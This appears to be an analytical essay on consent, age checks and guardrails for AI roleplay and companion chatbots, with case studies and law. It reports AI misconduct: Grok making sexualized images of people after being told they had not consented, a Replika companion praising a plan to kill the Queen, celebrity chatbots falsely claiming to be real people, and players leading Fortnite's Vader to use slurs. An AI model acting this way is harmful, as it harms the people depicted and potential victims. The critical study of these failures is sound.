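OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds on August 18, 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places people in this version if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version uses the same app as the adult version, with different settings, instructions and filters. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off.

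A parent and child can link their ChatGPT accounts if both agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Ann O'Leary saying the aim was to make the product safe "even if you don't use parental controls." That is the right aim because many parents don't use them.

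In the under-18 section of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even when it is non-graphic. Read literally, this would stop a 17-year-old from fighting a cult's guards with a sword, although she could buy a PEGI 16 video game that consists mostly of such fights. PEGI distinguishes between a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old, whereas ChatGPT for Teens puts everyone from 13 to 17 in one group. A single group is easier to enforce when the company is only guessing ages, but it gives older teenagers less freedom than they have in other games.

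The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" in October. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch.

| Protection | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| **Refusing explicit sexual roleplay** | It held up |
| **Alerting parents to danger** | No alerts from more than a dozen new linked accounts, despite explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating |
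| **Referring teenagers in crisis to help** | It missed more than one in four of the referrals that testers thought necessary |
| **Not talking like a friend** | It still did when a teenager treated it like a person |
| **Detecting minors registered as adults** | No test account ever switched to the teen version |

The alerts did work on accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that they depend on such a history, however serious a single message may be. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives examples from the same tests. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes, and another wrote about needing "a plan to end it". Neither conversation triggered an alert, and even an hour of such talk did not.

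OpenAI may have had a reason to wait for a pattern, since one dark line in a story could frighten a parent needlessly, but that can't excuse missing an hour of explicit statements. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial control.

OpenAI's own tests give a better impression. In August, OpenAI included dedicated under-18 tests in its safety reports for the first time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that the new model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The other categories were sexual content, emotional reliance, gore and self-harm. OpenAI trained the model to follow the teen rules rather than relying on filters alone. It drew the test cases from some of the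 hardest conversations in real use and warns that the scores don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI compared how well two models' replies followed its rules for teenagers, with the teen protections already on. The institute tested the whole product, including whether those protections came on. A better model won't turn on the protections for a 13-year-old whose account says she is 30, or send an alert to her mother.

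### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI doesn't routinely verify ages. Instead, a model predicts them from the age a person gives, the age of the account, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, and what they talk about. The institute's testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, and it acknowledged this, but OpenAI kept treating their accounts as adult accounts. Because the testers were only posing as teenagers, their habits may have resembled those of adults. Even so, the model should give a stated age of 13 more weight than the time of day someone uses ChatGPT.

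Namvarpour and colleagues had a smaller version of the same problem. To find relevant posts, they used GPT-4o mini to guess from the text whether a teenager had written each one. In a check of 1,000 posts, it found 74% of those written by teenagers, and about 95% of the posts it labeled as teenage were correct. If a service where one user in ten is a minor made errors at the same rates, then for every 1,000 users it would leave 26 minors in the adult version and put about 14 adults in the teen version. OpenAI has much more information than a single post and should do better. But any such system has a threshold, and lowering it to catch more minors will restrict more adults.

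A minor wrongly placed in the adult version gets none of the extra protection, while an adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses choices they are entitled to make and may have to prove their age to get them back. One person in the Reddit posts stopped using a platform that had put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face check, because they feared that hackers might identify them.

Age checks also affect what adults can choose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults that December. The company moved the date to early 2026 while it worked on age prediction, then postponed the feature again. An adult who wanted such stories could meet every standard for consent and still have to wait, partly because OpenAI could not reliably tell who was a child.

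### Making it easier for teenagers to leave

The reliable way out that Kukla describes matters especially to young people, who may start using an AI companion before they understand what it will come to mean to them. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one person was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with others to use a companion almost daily. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

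Some users noticed changes in themselves that they had never chosen. One found that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved, and another felt uncomfortably close to becoming those characters. Tabletop players would call this bleed. A content setting doesn't cover it, because the change comes from months of play and can happen without any single scene breaking a rule.

Losing access against their will can also hurt users. One minor had used an app to manage their mental health and lost it because of an age restriction. Others accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing the comfort and creative play too. They wanted time to adjust and an alternative. Character.AI gave its young users about four weeks, with a daily limit that shrank over that time, which is better than an overnight ban but still short for someone who has come to depend on a character.

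Namvarpour and colleagues draw on these accounts and earlier research to argue that services should help users leave, both technically and emotionally. Users should control what the companion remembers and be able to take their chat history with them. Services should give notice before a relationship ends and help people through the change. For a teenager who wants to stop, this might mean a goodbye that the character accepts without protest, a saved copy of the story, and a suggestion of someone to talk to.

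The evidence helps identify problems but is a poor guide to how common they are. The researchers searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and analyzed the 3,930 that remained. Teenagers who used a companion for a month and lost interest would rarely appear in this sample. The researchers didn't test any of the exit features they recommend.

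### When a calm choice no longer fits

Adults can also lose the ability to judge what is good for them, usually temporarily. Suppose Daniel turns on mature content in January because he likes grim war stories. In June he loses his job and his marriage, and the soldier he plays begins to talk about wanting to die. Daniel's settings still allow the scene, but he chose them for entertainment, and he may now be looking for a reason to kill himself.

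The reverse can also happen. Daniel might have ruled out suicide as a topic in January because he knew his own history, and in June he might ask the software to remove that limit. Normally a service should follow the latest instruction so that users can change their minds, but Daniel set this limit for exactly the kind of moment when he might ask to remove it.

A service could handle the second case by tightening any limit at once but waiting until the next day to loosen certain limits, such as one on suicide. Daniel would keep the final say, and a bad night would have time to pass. Someone might object that what he wants when calm shouldn't automatically override what he wants when unhappy. The one-day delay mostly meets this objection, because he can still loosen the limit if he wants the same thing the next day.

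For the first case, the service could ask users in advance what it should do if they ever seem to be in danger. At setup, Daniel could choose, for example, to have the game pause and ask whether he is all right. An interruption in June would then follow the choice he made. Many people will skip the question, though, so the service still needs a default.

The argument for stepping in without permission is that a needless interruption takes a few minutes of Daniel's time, while he might die if a crisis is missed. But interruptions also harm some users. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, people used fiction to approach painful experiences because the distance made them easier to handle, and one person found it easier to describe panic in a scene than to tell somebody directly. If the software breaks off whenever a character despairs, it takes that distance away from people who are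 using it well, and they may also learn to hide what they feel.

Telling the two apart is difficult. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically clear only from the whole conversation. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on these tests. OpenAI also uses what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The method should suit Daniel, whose war story might look harmless without the messages he sent the day before. It also means the company keeps track of his worst moments, which he may not have expected when he turned on mature content.

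California's SB 243 already settles part of the question by requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users of any age who express thoughts of suicide, including a referral to a crisis service. Adults can't opt out of this procedure, so it is a fixed guardrail.

A short interruption like this is easy to defend. The soldier stops talking, and the software drops the character, asks Daniel whether he means the story or himself, and tells him where he can get help. If he says it is only the story, the service should usually believe him and let him go on, while still refusing to encourage suicide or describe a method. It should not lock him out of the game or leave him on children's settings for the rest of the year without telling him. He would lose something he enjoys when he has already lost so much else, and the next time he felt desperate, he would have good reason not to say so.

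## Where does user consent fail people outside the game?

Suppose Daniel feels better by the autumn and writes his ex-wife into his war story, using her real name and photograph. His soldier takes her prisoner, and violent, sexual scenes follow. Daniel is calm and sober, has turned on mature content, and knows what he is asking for. He has fully consented, but his ex-wife has never heard of the game and so has not agreed to be in it.

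### Consent waives only the consenter's own claims

Normally, Maya may not make Ines sit through a torture scene she hates. If Ines agrees to one, she gives up her claim against it for the evening. Under an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, a willing person suffers no wrong. But the maxim covers only the person who is willing, so Ines can't waive Sam's claims, and Daniel can't waive his ex-wife's.

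A user-set boundary can settle only questions of harm to the user, because it records, at best, the user's own consent, and consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it. When Daniel loosens a setting, he removes his own objection to the content, but everyone else's objections remain as strong as they were.

The argument applies only to loosening limits. If Daniel rules out real people, nobody outside the game loses anything, so a service can safely leave that choice to him. The argument also doesn't show that a service should ban whatever an outsider dislikes. A novelist may lose readers to AI stories, but she has no right to their business. For each kind of harm, we have to ask whether the outsider has a claim, and the user's consent doesn't help answer that.

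Tabletop safety tools have the same gap, though it matters less there. If Tom bases the cultist on his boss, the boss will probably never hear of it. But an AI character can have the boss's photograph and voice, and strangers can talk to it at any hour. Kieserman and colleagues note that characters on Character.AI are public by default.

| Harm | Who suffers it? | Must the output leave the conversation? | Could the victim have set a limit? |
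|---|---|---|---|
| **Turning a real person into a character** | That person, or the family of someone who has died | Usually, but a public profile is enough | Only after finding the character |
| **Sexualized images of a real person** | The person in the picture | Disputed | Rarely before the image exists |
| **Sexual content depicting minors** | Any real child it depicts, and perhaps other children | Not if it uses a real child's picture | No; a child can't consent to it |
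| **Encouraging violence** | Whoever the user attacks | No; the user acts on it | No |
| **Dangerous information** | Anyone the user exposes to it | No; the user acts on it | No |

### The dead teenagers on Character.AI

Jennifer Crecente's ex-boyfriend killed her in 2006, when she was 18. On October 2, 2024, her father, Drew, received a Google alert about what looked like a new profile of her. A Character.AI user had made a chatbot with her full name and yearbook photo, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). The profile described her as a video game journalist, which she had never been. Her uncle founded a video game news site, so if an AI wrote the biography, it may have confused the two.

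Crecente told the newspaper that he was "looking for a big flashing red stop button". In effect, he wanted an X-Card for a game he wasn't playing. He had to email the company instead, while his brother complained publicly on X. Character.AI deleted the chatbot and said its terms already prohibited impersonation.

Crecente never talked to the chatbot. Its public profile was enough to hurt him, so a filter that checked every reply for sex and violence would have made no difference. He found the profile only because he runs a charity in his daughter's name and has an alert for mentions of her, which most bereaved families don't have.

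He asked for a deletion and, in a letter that his brother gave to The Daily Dot, demanded that the company block any further attempt to re-create her. This demand is a line in the tabletop sense, except that he was outside the game.

While suing Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia found a character based on him. *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a simple search by her lawyers turned up several more. One automated message read "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". The lawyers also found a call feature that used his voice. The BBC had earlier found characters based on two British teenagers, Molly Russell, who took her own life, and Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered.

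Character.AI removed the Setzer characters too. It told Nolan that users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it keeps adding names to a blocklist. Nobody could review that many characters by hand, but a company that relies on complaints leaves the people it has hurt to find the copies themselves. At a made-up rate of one unauthorized copy of a private person per 10,000 new characters, 200,000 new characters a day would leave 20 more people or families with a copy to find each day.

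A dead person can't object, so someone else has to object for them. The parents seem to have a strong claim here, because the characters publicly used their children's names and faces and mocked one boy's death, and weren't necessary to any story.

### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Famous people are easier to defend because they have lawyers and large audiences who notice misuse, but they also have less claim to keep their names out of other people's stories. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and others. Users made many of them, but a Meta employee made at least three. Her chatbots, including some of invented characters, had more than 10 million interactions in total.

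During several weeks of testing, the celebrity characters often insisted that they were the real people, made sexual advances and invited testers to meet them. When testers asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters produced lifelike images of the women in bathtubs or lingerie. Meta's spokesman said that the images broke company policy, but that the characters themselves were acceptable if Meta had labeled them as parodies, which it had not done for some of them.

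A character that claims to be Taylor Swift and invites a man to her home is hard to call a parody, because a parody depends on the audience knowing it isn't the real person. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, also doubted the parody defence. California law prohibits using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, except in work that is entirely new, and he told Reuters that these chatbots simply used the stars' images.

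The executive director of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA said that stalkers are already a serious problem for stars, and that some users might become attached to a chatbot that looks like a star and claims to be that star. Such a user could put the star in physical danger by going to her home, even if no messages were shared outside the chat.

A similar product can be acceptable to the person it imitates if she gives permission, as Caryn Marjorie did for CarynAI, a paid copy of her. Bhat criticizes CarynAI on behalf of its users, for selling them an illusion of access to Marjorie, whereas Swift would object that nobody asked her permission to imitate her.

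### Grok and the undressed photographs

The clearest case involves images made by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that has a public account on his social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

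They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the figure at 65%, or just over three million, but it also included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The lower estimate is safer to quote, though the difference may not matter to a woman whom Grok has put in a bikini. Computer Weekly describes a separate study of posts from the week around Christmas, in which 81% of the images of people in "minimal attire" showed people who presented as women.

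One woman wrote under a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". She stated her boundary clearly, but the picture was already public. The person who had requested it had presumably got what he wanted, and letting him choose his own content level would only have confirmed that he was happy with it.

X first restricted image creation to paying users, then said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

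The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok generated sexualized images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented. Giving Grok more information about the third party's boundaries would not have fixed this, because it lacked a rule that users couldn't override.

Grok was not the only source of such pictures. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and he quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbor without clothes. He also writes that the company blocked his organization's research into the problem.

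### Sexual content depicting minors

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualized images of children in its random sample of 20,000 Grok images, and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images in total. With a sample that size, the true number could be about a fifth higher or lower by chance. The count also depends on the definition of "sexualized", which here includes swimwear. Even the low end would mean thousands of images in under two weeks.

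A child in such a picture has a claim against it even if no one else sees it, and neither she nor her parents can waive that claim. In a milder example from the Meta investigation, a public chatbot imitating Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, produced a lifelike shirtless image of him and added, "Pretty cute, huh?" after a tester asked for a picture of him at the beach.

Invented teenagers are harder to judge from a character's description alone. Kieserman and colleagues found that 21% of the popular Character.AI characters whose creators gave an age included someone aged 13 to 17. Under-18s could still use the service then, and a fifth of the popular characters involved school, so many of these may have been classmates for teenage users. But the researchers also came across relationships between adults and minors, and one character described as a "pedophile" was still there several months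 after they reported it.

Wholly fictional material depicting minors is a problem for the argument from consent. If no real child appears in it or ever sees it, it is not obvious who else has a claim that Daniel cannot waive. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), when it struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show minors. In 2003, Congress responded with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including drawings. Britain has banned possession of certain non-photographic sexual images of children since 2010.

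A ban on fictional material therefore has to be justified by risk. An offender could use it to persuade a real child that sex with adults is normal, and a lifelike image could waste the time of investigators looking for a real victim. A service also can't be sure that an "invented" child isn't the user's niece. How often these things happen is uncertain. But the ban limits writers little, since a serious story can include abuse without sexual description, as when a tabletop group uses a veil. Latitude kept such a rule even after its 2021 filter enraged AI Dungeon's players, which suggests that the problem was the clumsy enforcement rather than the rule.

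### Encouraging violence

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages, many of them sexual, with a companion on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years.

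The Queen could not have set a boundary, because she did not know the conversation was taking place. The conversation could endanger her without any message leaving it, since Chail carried the crossbow himself. His own settings would not have protected her either. He wanted encouragement, so a companion that followed his wishes more faithfully would have been more dangerous.

The case does not prove that Replika caused the attack. Chail was psychotic by the time he reached the castle, but the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. Prosecutors said he was also avenging a massacre in British India and drawing on *Star Wars*. He might have gone to Windsor without the app, but his Replika companion praised his plan, which a film could not have done.

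Families in Texas have made a similar allegation in a lawsuit over Character.AI. According to Nolan, they say a chatbot told a 17-year-old that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The possible victims were the parents, who had tried to set a boundary on how long he used his devices, and the chatbot allegedly treated that boundary as a grievance.

A rule against this can still allow assassins in fiction. Tom's character can plot to kill an invented king, and the AI can play a delighted accomplice. It should stop playing when the target is a real person or the plan is for the user's real life. If it can't tell, it can step out of character and ask, as it should when Daniel's soldier wants to die.

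A user may also ask for dangerous technical information as part of a story. If the answer would work in reality, it could hurt people outside the game just as much when a fictional character gives it.

### What the law covers

The law has moved fastest on sexual images. In the United States, the main federal law, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by someone free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Someone who has merely not objected has therefore not consented. In tabletop terms, the rule is opt-in, and only the person in the picture can give consent.

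The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers AI images that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from an authentic picture of an identifiable person. Knowingly publishing one is a crime in certain circumstances. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains how those circumstances differ for adults and minors. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that Congress didn't define "publish". The law probably doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private, or someone who writes a sexual story, which isn't a visual depiction.

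Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and says it can apply to messaging and gaming platforms as well as social media. According to FTC warning letters to "nudify" sites, the platforms covered include public services that mainly host user-made content and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent.

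Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, describes a stricter criminal law. Sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent, including one made by AI, was already an offence. Since February 6, 2026, creating or requesting one without consent has also been an offence. If the image shows someone under 18, possessing it is itself an offence.

A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize publishing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply.

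| | Making a sexual deepfake of an adult | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal Act)** | Not covered unless someone publishes it | A crime if it looks authentic and other conditions apply |
| **United Kingdom** | A crime, as is asking for one | A crime |
| **European Union (2024 directive)** | Not covered unless someone makes it public | States must make it a crime if serious harm is likely |

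A 2011 EU directive required states to criminalize realistic child abuse images even if the children in them were not real. But it let states exempt anyone who made such an image purely for private use, provided that no real child's picture was used to make it and there was no risk of it spreading. The exemption depends on two factors that are also in the table of harms above: whether there is a real victim and whether the material can spread.

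Strict criminal law doesn't necessarily give a regulator power over the company behind an AI service. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography. Ofcom says a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search the web and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom could investigate X, where Grok's pictures spread, but in February it said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. So a person in Britain who asked for such an image could be committing a crime, while Ofcom had no power to examine how the company had made it.

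The investigation into X is slow too. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows it still open on October 14, nine months after it began, and now focused on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In September, it warned other companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. The European Commission and Britain's data protection regulator have also been investigating. The data protection case may matter most for private images, because it concerns how a company uses somebody's personal data, no matter who sees the result.

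### Private fantasies about real people

Daniel might say he never meant to show the story to anyone. People fantasize about exes, colleagues and film stars, and some write it down. His ex-wife has no right to control what he imagines, and it's hard to see why typing it would change that.

Some private roleplay about real people also helps the people who write it. One Reddit user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues replayed situations that had triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt, and called this an important part of their recovery. Someone might rehearse standing up to a violent father and want to call him by his name. A ban on real people in private text would also be hard to enforce without reading private stories.

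However, Daniel can't guarantee on his own that the material will never be shown, because a company's computers produce and store it. AI Dungeon's private stories, for example, leaked. Generating the material is therefore more like commissioning a picture than imagining one. A lifelike image also does more damage than a paragraph if it leaks, because people who see it may believe it is real.

This supports treating images and text differently. It makes sense to refuse lifelike sexual images of a real person without that person's permission, even in a private chat, since the harm can be severe and words can provide most of what the user loses. Private text deserves more freedom. The character "CEO Jungkook and you're his assistant", with over 25 million interactions, casts a real K-pop singer as a domineering boss. He might reasonably object to a public character that uses his name to flirt,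 but he has a much weaker claim against one fan's private romance. If Daniel starts asking when his ex-wife leaves work, however, he is no longer writing fiction, and the fact that the chat is private doesn't excuse it.

### Offence and satire

The cultist being interrogated isn't real, and people who never see the scene can suffer only from knowing that it exists. Many would find it disgusting, and some would be upset to learn that anyone enjoys it. If that were enough for a veto, every horror story would be forbidden, because someone objects to each one. A public page is different because people can come across it without choosing to, though browsing filters and age limits prevent much of that.

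Satire involves real people, usually against their will, and no democracy should let politicians veto every unflattering portrayal of themselves. The American law leaves some room for satire because it covers only images that look authentic. The 19th (2025) notes that a fake video of Donald Trump licking Elon Musk's feet, which spread widely that year, wouldn't necessarily qualify for removal. The video was crude and Trump had surely not consented to it, but few viewers would have thought it was real.

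Broader laws are riskier. Minnesota tried to ban "nudification" technology, which would cover private images that the federal Act misses, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, considers the law absurdly overbroad and clearly unconstitutional, though he has no sympathy for xAI or for apps that undress people.

A workable rule for roleplay could allow a character if a reasonable user would know that it is a joke and the joke doesn't need sexual content. This would allow a pompous AI Musk who runs a failing space colony, but not Meta's flirting Swift, which meets neither condition.

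### Does violent or sexual roleplay change behavior?

The broadest argument for fixed guardrails is that people who act out cruelty in fiction become crueller outside it. If so, almost any dark roleplay could harm third parties. Research on AI roleplay is too new to settle this, but psychologists have studied the effects of video games and pornography for decades.

The best evidence for an effect of violent games comes from studies that follow young people over time. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 such studies, with more than 17,000 participants. Those who played violent games more were somewhat more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial aggression. The standardized effect was about 0.08. If read as a correlation, this would mean violent games account for less than 1% of the differences in aggression between people.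 The studies measured behavior such as fighting at school, and very few participants would have gone on to commit serious violence.

On the other side, a 2019 study by Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggressive behavior in 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They used PEGI and ESRB ratings to judge how violent each game was, and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' behavior. They fixed their analysis in advance so they couldn't pick a favorable result afterwards. Simone Kühn and colleagues had some adults play *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months while others played *The Sims 3* or no game. The violent game did not make people measurably more aggressive. This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a survey, though a small trial could miss a small effect.

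Research on pornography is just as divided. Paul Wright, Robert Tokunaga and Ashley Kraus combined 22 studies in 2016 and found that people who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression. Most of those studies couldn't show whether the pornography use or the aggression came first. Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley later reviewed the evidence and found the link weak, particularly in better-designed studies.

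Roleplay may differ from pressing a button to fire a gun in a video game or watching violence on screen, because a roleplayer writes the threat and gets a reply to it. That could make the effect stronger, particularly for players who experience bleed. It could also make roleplay a better place to understand violence, since a character can plead, argue or forgive.

The current evidence doesn't justify taking away Tom's horror stories to protect strangers. A small average effect, if there is one, is a poor reason to restrict millions of adults who hurt nobody. That doesn't excuse the companion that praised Chail, because responding to a man's plan to kill someone is very different from letting him play a villain.

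### Boundaries set by the people depicted

If a user can't consent for a third party, the service could let third parties set their own limits. A takedown request works like an X-Card for someone outside the game. According to the FTC's public advice, a person can ask a platform to remove an intimate deepfake as well as a real intimate photo.

Like the X-Card, the Act's removal duty works only after the content has appeared, and its 48-hour limit is much slower than a tap. At the pace of those nine days, Grok would have posted roughly 400,000 more sexualized images of women in the time a platform may take to remove one. The duty also covers only identical copies that the platform knows about, and a user with an image generator can make a slightly different picture in seconds. Because the Act concerns intimate images, it would not have helped Drew Crecente.

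The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes that the Act also shields platforms from claims over content they remove in good faith, and that it gives victims no new right to sue. A platform therefore has good reason to delete a piece of satire even when it doubts the complaint against it. If a platform ignores a woman's request, she must hope that the FTC takes up her complaint. California's companion chatbot law, by contrast, lets users harmed by a chatbot sue for damages.

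A registry would let people set limits before anything happens. One already exists for intimate images. StopNCII, run by a British charity, converts a picture into a digital fingerprint on the owner's device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to block copies. The picture never leaves the device, but the fingerprint can't be used to recognize a new image of the same person. To do that, the registry would have to store people's faces, and a leak would hurt the people it was meant to protect. A registry could list names instead, but blocking a common name like Jennifer Smith would affect thousands of other people, even though blocking "Jennifer Crecente" would affect almost nobody else.

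Registries also work on an opt-out basis, so they protect only people who have heard of them. An opt-in rule would also protect people who haven't. OpenAI's Sora video app used an opt-in rule when it launched in September 2025, letting people record their own face and voice and decide who could use them. OpenAI was less careful about people who had died, and within weeks it had to stop videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful ones.

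Roleplay services could apply the stricter half of that model. A service would need a private person's permission before a character could use their face or voice, or appear in public under their name, and the person could later withdraw it. For someone who has died, close relatives could decide, and if they disagreed with each other, the service would not allow the character. Recognizable parody of public figures would need no permission unless it was sexual. Daniel could still write privately about his marriage, but the service would not animate his ex-wife's photograph without her permission, even if he confirmed that he was an adult.

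None of this can help the people an assassin or a poisoner might target. They can't register in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Somebody else has to set a limit on their behalf that stays in place even when the user asks to remove it.

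## How would adjustable boundaries work in a game with AI characters?

Players can't lift a limit that protects outsiders, but they can settle most other limits among themselves. That gets harder when an AI character joins a multiplayer game, because everyone nearby hears the character's lines and can influence what it says next.

### Darth Vader's first morning in *Fortnite*

Epic Games switched on an AI Darth Vader in Fortnite at 7 a.m. Eastern time on May 16, 2025. He answered voice and text chat from nearby players. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate, and he repeated the swear word as he scolded her for it.

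About 40 minutes later, another player posted a clip of Vader using a homophobic slur. The player had apparently asked him for British slang for cigarettes, since Vader mentions "the lexicon of carcinogens" just before the slur. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes other clips of him making offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people. Irvin and colleagues later called the slurs racial, but these two reports from that week describe homophobic ones.

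Epic announced at 11:19 that it had pushed a hotfix, a repair sent to a game while people are playing it. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes the company as saying it did this within 30 minutes of the swearing. Epic addressed the slur separately, saying it had changed how Vader responds to the prompt about carcinogens. Epic worked quickly, but players had already found and shared both problems.

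In both cases, Vader said the word while doing something that looked harmless, telling off a rude player or answering a question about vocabulary. A list of banned words might have caught both. It would be less effective against another trick PC Gamer mentions, a joke name that sounds obscene only when spoken. A filter that checks the text before a synthetic voice reads it aloud can miss such a name.

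Parents could restrict their child's contact with Darth Vader, and players could report him, but neither control let a player choose how Vader talked. A child who wanted to meet him without hearing swearing depended on Epic's filter and the behavior of nearby players.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had a different complaint. The following Monday, it filed an unfair labor practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. According to Newsday, the union alleged that the company had replaced actors' work with AI-generated voices without giving notice or offering to bargain. James Earl Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice, and SAG-AFTRA said it welcomed the right of performers and their estates to control AI copies of their voices. But the union was acting for the other performers who used to imitate Vader in video games, and the family could not give up those performers'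 right to bargain.

### What studios can set

Epic has since built a tool that lets outside developers add AI characters to islands, the games they make inside *Fortnite*. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) explains that a developer describes who a character is, what it knows and how it behaves, then picks a voice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes the replies during play. In Epic's example, players who want to enter a tournament must reach a certain level and persuade an AI character that they are worthy before the game opens the city gates. When Epic announced the tool in April 2026, developers could test it but not publish islands that used it until a later beta release.

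Epic kept some decisions for itself. It put safety layers over the model to hold characters to *Fortnite*'s developer rules, and it added rules specifically for AI characters. Developers may not create an AI character that gives medical or mental health guidance or plays a romantic partner, and they may not try to get around the safety systems. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) lists other detailed limits. Since August 2025, islands may include a blood-like substance, but only with fantasy creatures and only if it looks unrealistic, for instance because it isn't red. Realistic gore is still forbidden, so no island could show the cultist's burns realistically, even to adults who had all asked for them.

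Convai, a company that sells AI characters to game studios, leaves more to the studio. Convai's *Experience Safety Overview* (2024) describes these controls:

| Control | What the studio chooses |
|---|---|
| **Allowed and denied topics** | What the character may discuss, and what it must avoid |
| **Blocked words** | Words that the software removes from replies |
| **Response scale, 1 to 5** | How closely the character sticks to the facts the studio supplied; the default is 3 |
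| **Narrative design** | Which question or subject should follow a player's answer |

Convai also checks replies for violence, hate, harassment, self-harm and sexual content. If a player's message sets off this filter, the character delivers a scripted notice that the message broke the studio's community guidelines and tries to change the subject. Because the categories include an intention to harm oneself, a player who confides that she wants to hurt herself could hear that she has broken the rules, unless the studio writes a better message for that case. A plea to stop a violent scene might also set off the filter, so a game should check a player's message for a safety signal before checking it for forbidden content.

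Studios make all of these choices, and Convai's guide doesn't describe a menu for players. Epic's tool has two features that a studio could use to build one. Developers can change a character's instructions while the game is running, so they could add Ines's limits as she walks up to the character. The model can also return a value, such as the status of a mission, that triggers an event in the game. A studio could use such a value to end a scene when the model detects an indirect refusal.

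If a gate opens only after a conversation, and Ines's limits cut that conversation short, she is stuck outside. She may then loosen her limits just to get in, so the studio has to give her another way through.

### Combining several players' limits

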